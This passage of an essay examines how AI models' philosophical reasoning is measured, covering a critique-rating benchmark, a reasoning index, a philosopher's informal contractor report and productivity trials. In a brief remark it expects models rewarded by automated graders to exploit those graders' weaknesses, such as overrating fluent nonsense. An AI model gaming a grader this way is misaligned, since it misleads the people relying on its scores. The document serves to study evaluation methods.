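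Suppose half the critiques are model-written with an average rating of 0.2, the other half average 0.5, and ratings within each half have a standard deviation of 0.3. A grader could then reach a correlation of 0.45 with the ratings, or an LMCA score of 45, by recognising which critiques were model-written and giving every critique its group's average, without understanding any of the arguments.

Models don't necessarily use the shortcut, and some make the opposite mistake. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an attempt to turn Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small model from Alibaba, into a better automated grader. One test set included critiques that the human expert had rated 0.1 or lower. Before training, Qwen rated 29% of the model-written ones (about 17 of 58) at 0.9 or higher, compared with 10% of the human-written ones (about 4 of 42). These samples are small, so the exact percentages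 are uncertain, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

One explanation is that the grader gave fluent, confident writing high scores regardless of its quality. Another is that the team had chosen some of the model-written critiques because automated graders overrated them. The researchers consider this selection effect fairly weak, since they did not choose critiques for being overrated by Qwen in particular. The untrained model also gave very poor human-written critiques an average of 0.62, so its scores were far too high for both human and model writing.

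For training, the model chose a digit from 0 to 9 without writing out any reasoning, and its rating was the average of the digits weighted by their probabilities. The researchers trained it towards a bell curve centred on the human rating, so that a near miss incurred only a small penalty. Had they trained it only on the average, it could have produced a middling rating by splitting its probability between 0 and 9.

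After training, the model rated none of the worthless critiques 0.9 or higher, whoever had written them. Its rankings also improved, so it had not simply lowered all its ratings. Across five splits of the data, training closed around half the gap between the original model and Claude Opus 4.8. On the split where the researchers trained the model for longer, the ranking loss fell from 0.111 to 0.053.

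The improvement also held when the researchers reworded the critiques, so the model hadn't just memorised certain phrases. Translation into Mandarin gave mixed results at first and clear gains after longer training. The researchers say some superficial clue might still remain after rewording. For example, the model may have learned that critiques of the form "this ignores other factors" usually get low marks, which is a useful rule but doesn't require following the argument.

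The trained model also learned from the expert ratings in LMCA, which are mostly Cooper's, and the researchers tested it against ratings from the same source, so its lower error may partly reflect her particular preferences. The researchers hope to use such graders to reward other models for good arguments, but they expect those models to exploit the graders' weaknesses.

### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

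*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, August 2026) presents an index that combines LMCA with two other tests, ACCoRD and DTBench. LMCA makes up 60% of the index, and the other two make up 20% each. Four of the researchers work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and two at Anthropic.

ACCoRD checks whether a model's stated probabilities and preferences fit together. For example, the researchers ask one copy of a model how likely A is, and another how likely it is that A and B are both true. The second probability can't be higher than the first, whatever A and B are, so nobody needs to know the true probabilities. Models generated almost 14,000 such constraints, of 18 types. The index uses only the 567 that the researchers checked and approved.

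A model can pass many of these checks without thinking. If it answers 50% to every question, it rates A at least as likely as A and B together, and its probabilities for A and not-A add up to 100%. A question with three mutually exclusive options would catch it, because its answers would add up to 150%. A thoughtful but wrong theory would pass every check. Cooper and colleagues mainly focus on failed checks, and argue that you can't by default trust a model's reasoning on questions where its answers conflict, which seems right.

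They also treat general inconsistency as a sign of poor reasoning, but that link is less certain. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) measured the probabilities that models assign to logically related statements and found that larger models were not always more consistent. It warns against concluding that larger models reason worse overall, because they may become less consistent on one kind of constraint but more robust in other ways.

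*VAL-Bench* (2025) tests whether models are consistent on disputed political and social issues, using 115,000 pairs of prompts that invite opposite stances. Consistency ranged from about 10% to 80% across models. A model that stays neutral on both prompts counts as consistent, so a high rate may reflect caution rather than a worked-out view.

DTBench has 407 multiple-choice decision theory questions with an answer key, mostly about situations like Newcomb's problem, where somebody has predicted your choice or a copy of you faces the same one. Philosophers disagree about what to do in these cases, but a question about the expected winnings given each choice still has a correct answer. In Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or together with a box containing $1,000, and the closed box contains $1,000,000 only if the predictor expected you to take it alone. If the predictor is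 right 99% of the time, your expected winnings are 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 given that you take one box, and 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000 given that you take both. Many philosophers would still take both boxes because the money is already in place. Another 130 questions ask what the model would recommend, and these don't count towards the score.

Oesterheld, who has published on decision theory, wrote nearly all the questions, and Cooper checked every answer. Epoch AI reports that random guessing would score 40%. Claude Fable 5 scored 98%, so the test can hardly distinguish between the best models any more.

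Other questions about arguments that have answer keys have also become too easy for AI. The LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, includes questions about which statement, if true, would refute an argument. Cooper and colleagues point out that this is a yes-or-no version of centrality. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that an AI system got full marks on the exam.

### What a score of 73.6 means

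On all three tests, 0 corresponds to random guessing. Cooper and colleagues estimate that an ideal model would score about 85 on LMCA because the human ratings are noisy, and close to 100 on the other two. The ceiling for the index is therefore

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

By the earlier calculation, a ceiling of 85 corresponds to a reliability of about 0.72 (0.85²), which is high for judgements of this kind. The ceiling for predicting philosophers in general would be lower if philosophers unconnected to the team agreed with its members less than the members agree with each other.

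On 10 August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest LMCA score, 73.6 (95% confidence interval ±2.1). Companies have released newer models since, so the top score has probably risen. Scores had climbed in a roughly straight line since late 2024, and the researchers loosely expected them to start approaching LMCA's upper limit in about a year.

The near-perfect DTBench results raise the total. If Opus 5 matched Fable 5's 98% on DTBench, it would score about 97 on a scale where guessing scores 0, which would contribute 19 of its 73.6 points. The other 54 points would come from LMCA and ACCoRD, which are worth 80 points together, so its weighted average on those two tests would be about 68. The confidence interval probably reflects the limited number of questions, and it can't include the effect of choosing different raters.

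Anthropic helped to make the index, announced it on its research blog and has the top-ranked model. In the 2025 paper, which also had an Anthropic co-author, OpenAI's GPT-5 came first, so there is no clear sign of favouritism. But outsiders need permission to use the LMCA data. Restricting access makes it harder for developers to train on the questions and for critics to check the ratings. Epoch AI also lists the scores, but it takes them from the index's own leaderboard, so its chart isn't an independent check.

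### Judging arguments and writing them

None of the three tests scores philosophy that the model itself has written. A model may be good at criticising other people's arguments but have few ideas of its own, and the index would not show this. Chen and colleagues found that models that did a task better were also better at judging work on it, but their tasks had known answers.

Cooper and colleagues have a partial solution. They take a position with three rated critiques, have one model write a fourth, and have a second model rate it using the rubric and the three rated examples. They say this gives fairly accurate ratings and hope to add it to the index. It would come closer to measuring what Greco asked for, which was the challenges facing somebody who holds two views at once.

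The Qwen experiment shows that an automated grader can overrate fluent nonsense, so this plan risks rewarding models for writing it. Writing critiques is also only part of philosophy. Philosophers notice questions nobody has asked, draw new distinctions and build theories.

Other researchers have scored the reasoning that models write. For *MoReBench*, Chiu and colleagues (2025) had moral philosophers write rubrics for 1,000 moral dilemmas, with more than 23,000 criteria. A criterion might cover whether the answer identifies a certain consideration, weighs a trade-off or gives practical advice. This approach doesn't require agreement about the right decision, but an answer that lists every consideration may score well even if it weighs them badly. Models' results on mathematics, programming and science tests didn't predict their scores on *MoReBench*.

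Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) compared six models with professional philosophers and ordinary people in *Discerning What Matters*. They scored moral competence in five parts, including picking out the morally relevant features of a case and recognising when more information is needed. On the short, tidy dilemmas common in earlier research, the models generally beat the non-experts. When the researchers buried the relevant features among irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse than people. The models are now old, but the comparison still shows why the choice of task matters. The writer of a tidy dilemma has already decided which facts are important, much as the writers of GDPval's detailed requests had.

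*Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* reports low scores for twelve leading models on a small test of that skill. In follow-up experiments, the researchers traced much of the shortfall to the required output format and the way they had framed the task.

Philosophy Bench measures whether models lean towards duties or outcomes, not how well they reason. According to The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals*, it gives models 100 dilemmas, and a panel of three models votes on which way each response leans. Two of the judges, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are also among the models tested. Opus 4.7 went along with only 24% of the requests that would break a duty. That is useful to know before giving a model a job, but leaning towards one ethical theory isn't a mistake, since philosophers are split almost evenly between the main ones.

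### Submitting to a journal

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) suggests testing models in the ways people already judge each other's work, for example by whether they can publish an article in a law review. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as human ones, and according to the newsletter this went very smoothly.

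A philosophy journal could do something similar. Its reviewers would judge a complete paper, including whether the question is worth asking and whether the answer is new. LMCA covers neither of these. The reviewers would also come from outside the company that made the model.

Philosophy reviewers have no marking scheme as precise as the Olympiad's, though, and peer reviewers often disagree, so a single acceptance would be weak evidence. If each journal has a 5% chance of accepting a mediocre paper, a developer who sends 20 such papers to different journals has a 64% chance of at least one acceptance (1 − 0.95²⁰) and can leave the rejections unreported.

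To prevent this, the developer could announce the number of submissions in advance and publish every decision along with the reviewers' reports. The developer would need the editors' consent, partly because reviewers are unpaid and may object to working on a company's test. Editors could mix the AI papers with ordinary submissions and tell reviewers that some papers may come from a model, but not which ones. They could then ask the reviewers to guess whether a person or a model wrote each paper, to check whether the blinding worked.

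## How much weight does a contractor's informal report of progress deserve?

An informal report describes how well models perform without giving a recorded sample, a protocol or scores. It can be available long before a published study, because journals take months to review a paper and a philosopher who questions AI models every week will form an opinion of them sooner. The linguist's recollection of his weekly yield was an informal report. Daniel Greco, the Yale philosopher who asked a model about functionalism and the design argument, gave a fuller one in a 2026 essay for the Chronicle of Higher Education.

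Leiter Reports quoted a long passage from the essay in early June. A month later, Greco added details in *对话｜硅谷为何争抢哲学家？* (2026), an interview with the Chinese news site The Paper (澎湃新闻). He started the work in April, partly for a technology company and partly for third parties that collect philosophical data from him and resell it. Either he or the company writes a series of prompts, and he grades the model's answers and looks for mistakes.

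### Greco's three claims

Greco's first claim is that finding errors in the best models' philosophy now takes hours of paid expert work. He was reporting recent experience, as he had been doing that work for about two months when the essay came out. But we can't calculate an error rate from hours per error without knowing how long each question takes. If he finds one error every three hours, the model fails one in 18 of his questions (about 6%) if each takes ten minutes to write and check, but one in three if each takes an hour.

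Some of those hours also go into proving that an error is real. Greco told the interviewer that his favourite kind of project is to find a case where the model goes wrong, then use AI to run many further checks to confirm the failure. He says the remaining errors are subtle. As with the linguist's weekly yield, stricter checks or subtler errors could add hours even if the model failed just as often.

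Greco also says that these errors typically require misleading prompts. An example might be "Why did David Lewis deny that other possible worlds are real?", when Lewis famously insisted that they are. The model may do well on plain questions, or misleading prompts may just be the quickest way to find failures, which Greco was paid to do. To tell, we would need to know how many plain questions he tried and how many the model got wrong. Misleading prompts matter outside these projects too, since a student who has mixed up two philosophers may write one by accident.

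Greco's third and most striking claim is that when he puts a difficult question plainly, the model usually understands his point and answers better than he would expect from his graduate students. Asking questions this way is closer to ordinary use than searching for failures is, but his evidence is one example question and his own judgement. Neither the passage on Leiter Reports nor the interview names the model, includes its answer or gives the number of questions. He knew that a model had written the answers, and he doesn't mention a second philosopher grading them.

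Greco bases his comparison with graduate students on what he expects of them, not on anything they wrote. He doesn't say whether he has in mind a student who gets his question without warning in a seminar or one who has a day and a library, and the first would probably do much worse.

### What the replies reported

The replies on Leiter Reports include some quite different experiences:

| Who | Model | Task | Verdict |
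|---|---|---|---|
| Greco | Leading models, unnamed | A plain but difficult question | Better than he would expect from his graduate students |
| First commenter | Free version of Claude | Questions, followed by objections | Reasonable at first, then the answers fall apart |
| Second commenter | Paid version of a leading model, usually with the longest thinking time | An overview of an issue, or tensions between ideas | Competent |
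| Second commenter | The same | An outline for a good epistemology paper | Not good |
| Third commenter | Latest paid version of Claude | Proofs and error-checking for the commenter's own paper | As good as a graduate student at spotting errors |
| Greco, in the interview | Unnamed | A whole philosophy paper | Unoriginal and a bit boring |

Only the first commenter really contradicts Greco. This person had tested Claude that same week and found that it could hint at a problem with a view but couldn't construct a valid argument against it. Any valid argument it mentioned came from somewhere else. The commenter doubted that a much more capable model was behind the paywall, but admitted they couldn't explain the disagreement with Greco.

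The model's version and settings could explain much of the disagreement. The two commenters who used paid models were much closer to Greco's view, and the second said that a question like his would get a competent answer. Thinking time could matter even within one product, because a model that stops early has less chance to detect a gap in its argument.

The tasks also differed. Greco describes the model's answer to a question, while the first commenter describes what happened after objecting to an answer. Both reports could be true of the same model, because a model can give an impressive answer and then fail to defend it against the first objection. Greco and the second commenter agree that the results aren't good for whole papers.

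Greco and the commenter may also have been using different standards. Suppose 30% of a model's answers contain an invalid step, compared with 50% of graduate students' answers. Greco could truthfully say that the model does better than his students, and the commenter that it often fails to produce a valid argument.

Someone could check whether the two reports still disagree by giving the first commenter's questions and objections to the model Greco used. If its answers still failed under questioning, Greco's praise would apply only to first answers. If they withstood it, the commenter's report would be mostly about the free version.

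They might still disagree about originality. The first commenter faults Claude because its valid arguments come from elsewhere, while Greco thinks his question required a new answer. To settle this, they would have to agree on how much an old objection can change before it counts as new.

Another disagreement is about what philosophy is for, and better testing wouldn't resolve it. In Leiter Reports' *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, Dan Kaufman argues that philosophy is more like literature than science and partly expresses the philosopher's own history and voice. David Wallace replies that if the value of a book like Daniel Dennett's *Elbow Room* lies mostly in how Dennett came to write it, an AI model can't do philosophy. But if the value lies in what the book gives readers, the question is whether a model can produce a text that good, and Wallace thinks current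 models definitely can't. Testing could help answer that question, but even if a model beat every graduate student at Yale in a blind comparison, Kaufman would have no reason to change his mind.

### What 30 questions without an error would show

Suppose Greco had reported that he asked a model 30 plain questions and found no errors. If the model fails a share *p* of such questions, and the questions are independent, it has a (1 − *p*)³⁰ chance of getting through all 30. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

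(1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 0.095.

The model could therefore still be failing nearly one question in ten. After *n* questions without an error, the highest failure rate that can't be ruled out is roughly 3/*n*, which gives 10% here. For the single question that Greco published, the exact formula rules out only failure rates above 95%. He has obviously asked many more, so a count of them would make his report much more informative.

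Questions from one person are often not independent. A philosopher might ask six versions of each of five problems. If the model always gets either all six versions of a problem right or all six wrong, the 30 questions carry only as much information as five. The upper limit is then 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45%.

The calculation also assumes that the philosopher notices every error. The clinicians in *FindTheFlaws* recognised only 44% of the flawed answers to hard medical questions. If the philosopher did equally badly, finding no errors in 30 answers would be compatible with a true error rate of about 22% (0.095/0.44). Philosophers may well do better at finding flaws in arguments, but probably not at noticing when a model misdescribes a book they haven't read.

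Even with independent questions and a perfect grader, the limit applies only to the kind of question asked. Error-free first answers to epistemology questions are weak evidence of how well the model knows the history of philosophy or handles objections.

Reports of failure have fewer of these problems. One documented mistake shows that a model can make that kind of mistake, however the tester found it. But it doesn't show how often that happens, and the first commenter on Leiter Reports doesn't give a count.

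### Who gets hired and who speaks up

Philosophers who think the technology is worthless or harmful are less likely to apply for this work or accept an offer to do it. Greco told 澎湃新闻 that he took the job mostly out of curiosity and had no ethical objections. Confidentiality agreements limit what contractors can say. Among those who can speak, somebody with a surprising story has more reason to write an essay than somebody who found the work dull, and editors have more reason to publish it. Editors also choose the headline. Greco didn't choose the one on his essay, which was about training AI to replace himself, and he considers it exaggerated.

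This kind of selection can remove most of a report's value as evidence. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that the best models match good graduate students on questions like Greco's. Perhaps 60% of philosophers in his position would be as impressed as he is if the models do match them, and 20% would be if they don't. If you had picked Greco at random from these philosophers and asked his opinion, his answer should have raised your estimate to 75%.

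But Greco volunteered his report. If 20 philosophers do this work, and each has a 20% chance of being impressed even if the models fall short, there is a 99% chance that at least one will be impressed (1 − 0.8²⁰) and might write about it. One enthusiastic essay is then almost no evidence that the models do well, and you would need to hear from the other 19.

This is too harsh on Greco's report as a whole, because he published his question, so anyone can put it to a current model and judge the answer. Readers can't check his general impression that way. The second commenter's remark about questions like his also gives his third claim a little independent support.

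Financial interest probably plays a small part in his case, since he says the pay is decent but far from life-changing, and teaching is still his main job. Contractors in general have mixed incentives. Saying that errors take hours to find helps justify their fees, but saying that models no longer make errors would suggest that nobody needs to hire them.

Philosophers who work full-time for AI companies have more at stake. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Yale, calls departures from philosophy departments a "haemorrhaging" in Hindustan Times' *Why big AI labs are hiring so many philosophers*. Iason Gabriel, a senior philosopher at Google DeepMind, partly credits philosophical training for an industry-wide fall in hallucinations (false statements that models make up). He may be right, but he is praising his own profession's contribution to his employer's product. Developers changed many other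 things about their models at the same time, so the fall alone can't show what philosophy contributed.

Professional pride can bias a report in the opposite direction. Greco says he was anxious and defensive when he asked a model to write philosophy papers, because he doesn't want to be fully replaced yet. His praise for the model's short answers is more believable because it goes against that interest. But he found its papers boring, which is the result a worried philosopher would hope for. A commenter on Leiter Reports gave a model some of their own papers, asked for a new one in the same style and was unimpressed, but conceded that this might be "just ego speaking".

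Readers can't always be sure that a person wrote the report. Under Kaufman's post, one commenter ran another's long comment through an AI detector, which classified it as entirely AI-generated, though detectors make mistakes. The accused commenter replied that the arguments mattered more than their origin. That defence works for an argument but not for an account of testing a model, which is worthless if nobody did the testing.

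### Remembering older models

Any report of progress compares today's models with earlier ones, usually from memory. Greco recalls that when ChatGPT first appeared, his philosopher friends enjoyed posting screenshots of its sillier mistakes. They presumably left out the adequate answers, so anyone who remembers early ChatGPT from the screenshots will think it was worse than it was. Greco is comparing those mistakes with the ordinary answers of current models.

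Greco also says that until November 2025 he considered models' philosophy superficial because they wrote fluent sentences but couldn't sustain a complex argument. The models changed in the following months, but he also started spending paid hours with them, perhaps using better versions or longer thinking times than before. Some of what he experienced as progress may have come from looking more closely.

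Scores on the critique-rating test in the Conceptual Reasoning Index suggest he was right that models were improving. The scores had been rising fairly steadily since late 2024, about a year before he changed his mind. Someone who tries a model once or twice a year will see steady improvement as a series of jumps.

### When standards change too

The best evidence on how philosophers' opinions of models compare with their ratings comes from a three-year study in China, *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (Meng, Ye and colleagues, 2025). It followed 16 philosophy scholars and students, a few of whom missed a year or dropped out. Each year the participants gave interviews, wrote questions they thought would tell people and models apart, and rated anonymous answers on a five-point scale. Eleven philosophers with PhDs wrote the human answers.

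| Year | Model | Average score, model | Average score, philosophers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 |

In 2025 the model's average was higher on all six qualities that participants rated, including originality (3.8 against 3.6). In interviews the same year, participants denied more firmly than before that a model could think philosophically at all, and named originality as one of its weaknesses. We might conclude from the interviews alone that the model was falling further behind.

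In *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, on his philosophy news blog Daily Nous, Weinberg (2026) discusses two explanations. Participants may have raised their standards for AI to protect their profession. Or, as the researchers suggest, spending time with AI may have led them to think harder about which parts of philosophy depend on human experience and commitment. Weinberg suspects a bit of both. Under either explanation, a philosopher who says that AI "can't really do philosophy" may be using a stricter standard than they did two years ago.

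The study's preprint describes the statistical analysis as ongoing and gives no figures for how far raters agreed. Each philosopher answered only one question a year, for 40 yuan (about $6), so they may not have tried very hard. Raters may also have recognised the model's style, as GDPval's graders could have. The small difference in originality is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4.5 was more original than the professors.

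The human scores rose by 0.46 points over the period, although the same 11 people wrote the answers and presumably didn't become much better philosophers in two years. Easier questions, more effort or more generous raters could explain the rise, and any of these could have raised the model's score too. The model gained 1.50 points in total but only 1.04 relative to the human answers, so nearly a third of its apparent progress may have had nothing to do with the model. Someone who only remembers being less impressed two years ago can't make this correction, because they have no human answers to compare against.

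### Developers who only felt faster

People can misjudge even their own work with AI. METR, a research non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial with experienced open-source developers from February to June 2025. It randomly assigned their tasks to be done with or without AI tools and recorded how long each took. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) notes that the developers thought the tools were speeding them up.

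These were skilled people working on familiar code, and they got the direction of the effect wrong. It is hard to compare how long a task took with how long it would have taken otherwise, because nobody experiences both. Work that takes less effort may also feel quicker than it is.

A second experiment began in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers, as METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) explains. This table converts the results of both experiments, including those that METR (2026) reported in February, to a task that takes 60 minutes without AI:

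| Group | Estimated time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Developers in early 2025 | 71 minutes | 61 to 83 |
| Some of the same developers, in the later experiment | 49 minutes | 37 to 65 |
| New recruits, in the later experiment | 58 minutes | 51 to 65 |

Both of the later intervals include 60 minutes, which would mean AI had no effect, and METR considers the new data unreliable. The second row therefore doesn't prove that AI now makes developers 18% more productive, although some people online took it that way. Developers increasingly refused to take part if it meant working without AI, or held back the tasks on which they expected it to help most. The remaining tasks were probably ones where AI made less difference, so the true speed-up could be much larger than the estimate. METR thinks AI probably did speed developers up by late 2025, but can't say by how much.

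METR therefore can't tell whether the developers who felt faster in late 2025 were wrong, though it could for the earlier group. Some reported very large speed-ups, but METR warns that such estimates can be quite unreliable.

The comparison with Greco is imperfect because he was judging the quality of answers, and philosophers have a lot of practice at that. The trial is most relevant to his claim about hours. His clients may have records of how long he worked, but he never timed the earlier work, when he thinks errors were much quicker to find.

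Hours of work are also becoming harder to compare. Many developers now run several AI agents at once, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so the time a task takes no longer equals the human effort spent on it. Greco has AI run some of the checks on errors he finds, so an hour of his time in 2026 may cover more testing than an hour would have in 2023.

Experts' impressions can therefore be too favourable, like those of the developers in early 2025, or less favourable than their own blind ratings, like those of the philosophers in China. Discounting every enthusiastic report can't correct for both.

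### What informal reports are good for

Informal reports are quick to produce. Greco's essay came out about two months before the Conceptual Reasoning Index, and he needed no funding, raters or rubric to write it. In fields where nobody has built a test, such reports may be the only evidence. Developers can also run better versions of a model internally than the public can buy, so a contractor may have tried a version that outside researchers haven't.

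Informal reports can also draw attention to failures that tests weren't designed to find. In *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools*, Ye, Moore and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 professional philosophers, who didn't find language models useful for their thinking, partly because, they said, the models lacked memory, beliefs and consistency. In 2025 a participant in the study by Meng and colleagues challenged a model's argument for free will. He said it repeated its original points or brought in an irrelevant theory, and didn't seem to feel the pressure of an objection as a person would. In 2026 the first commenter on Leiter Reports found that Claude's answers didn't hold up under questioning.

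These people used different models and probably didn't influence one another, yet all three reports suggest that models are bad at holding and defending a position in conversation. The reports don't show how common the problem is or whether the best current models still have it. But researchers can now test for a specific weakness that they wouldn't have found from the scores. The philosophy tests described earlier mostly score a single response. In the Chinese study, the researchers started a fresh session after each question, so raters never saw the model answer an objection.

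Reports of surprising successes are useful in the same way. If a philosopher reports that a model answered a question nobody expected it to handle, others can try similar questions the same afternoon. The report can be a strong reason to run a test even when it is weak evidence about the result.

### How to turn a report into usable evidence

A contractor could check an impression like Greco's in a few weeks. Confidentiality may rule out the client's questions or unreleased models, so it would be best to write new questions and test a publicly released version.

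1. Write 30 plain questions on different topics before seeing any answers. Write misleading questions as a separate set and report their results separately.
2. Record the date and each model's exact version and settings. Put each question in a fresh conversation and save the first answer.
3. Give the same questions to an older model, if it is still available, so that nobody has to rely on memory.
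4. Ask graduate students to answer the questions, with a stated time limit and the same books or web access every time.
5. Remove names and formatting, shuffle the answers, and have two philosophers grade them separately. At least one should have no paid work for an AI company. They should mark errors, choose the best answer to each question, and guess which answers came from a model.
6. Mix in a few answers with known errors, to see how many the graders catch.
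7. Put one prepared objection to each model answer and grade the reply separately.
8. Publish every result, including abandoned questions, along with who paid for the work and what the contributors aren't allowed to discuss.

Without the planted errors and the objections, each philosopher would have 90 answers to grade. At ten minutes each, that is 15 hours per grader, or 30 hours for both. At the $65 an hour that OpenTrain AI offered its philosophy lead, the grading would cost about $2,000, plus the students' pay.

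Thirty questions are enough to detect a large difference between models and students, but not a small one. If a grader had no real preference between the model's answers and the students', a split at least as uneven as 20 to 10 would happen by chance about 10% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 21 to 9 about 4% of the time. If the model is better than the students on most questions, as Greco suggests, a test of this size has a good chance of showing it.

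A contractor with no time for any of this can still keep a log and report, for example, "I asked this model 40 questions in May, found three errors, and spent six hours looking." That is still an informal report if the questions and answers aren't published, but readers can compare its error rate with another contractor's.
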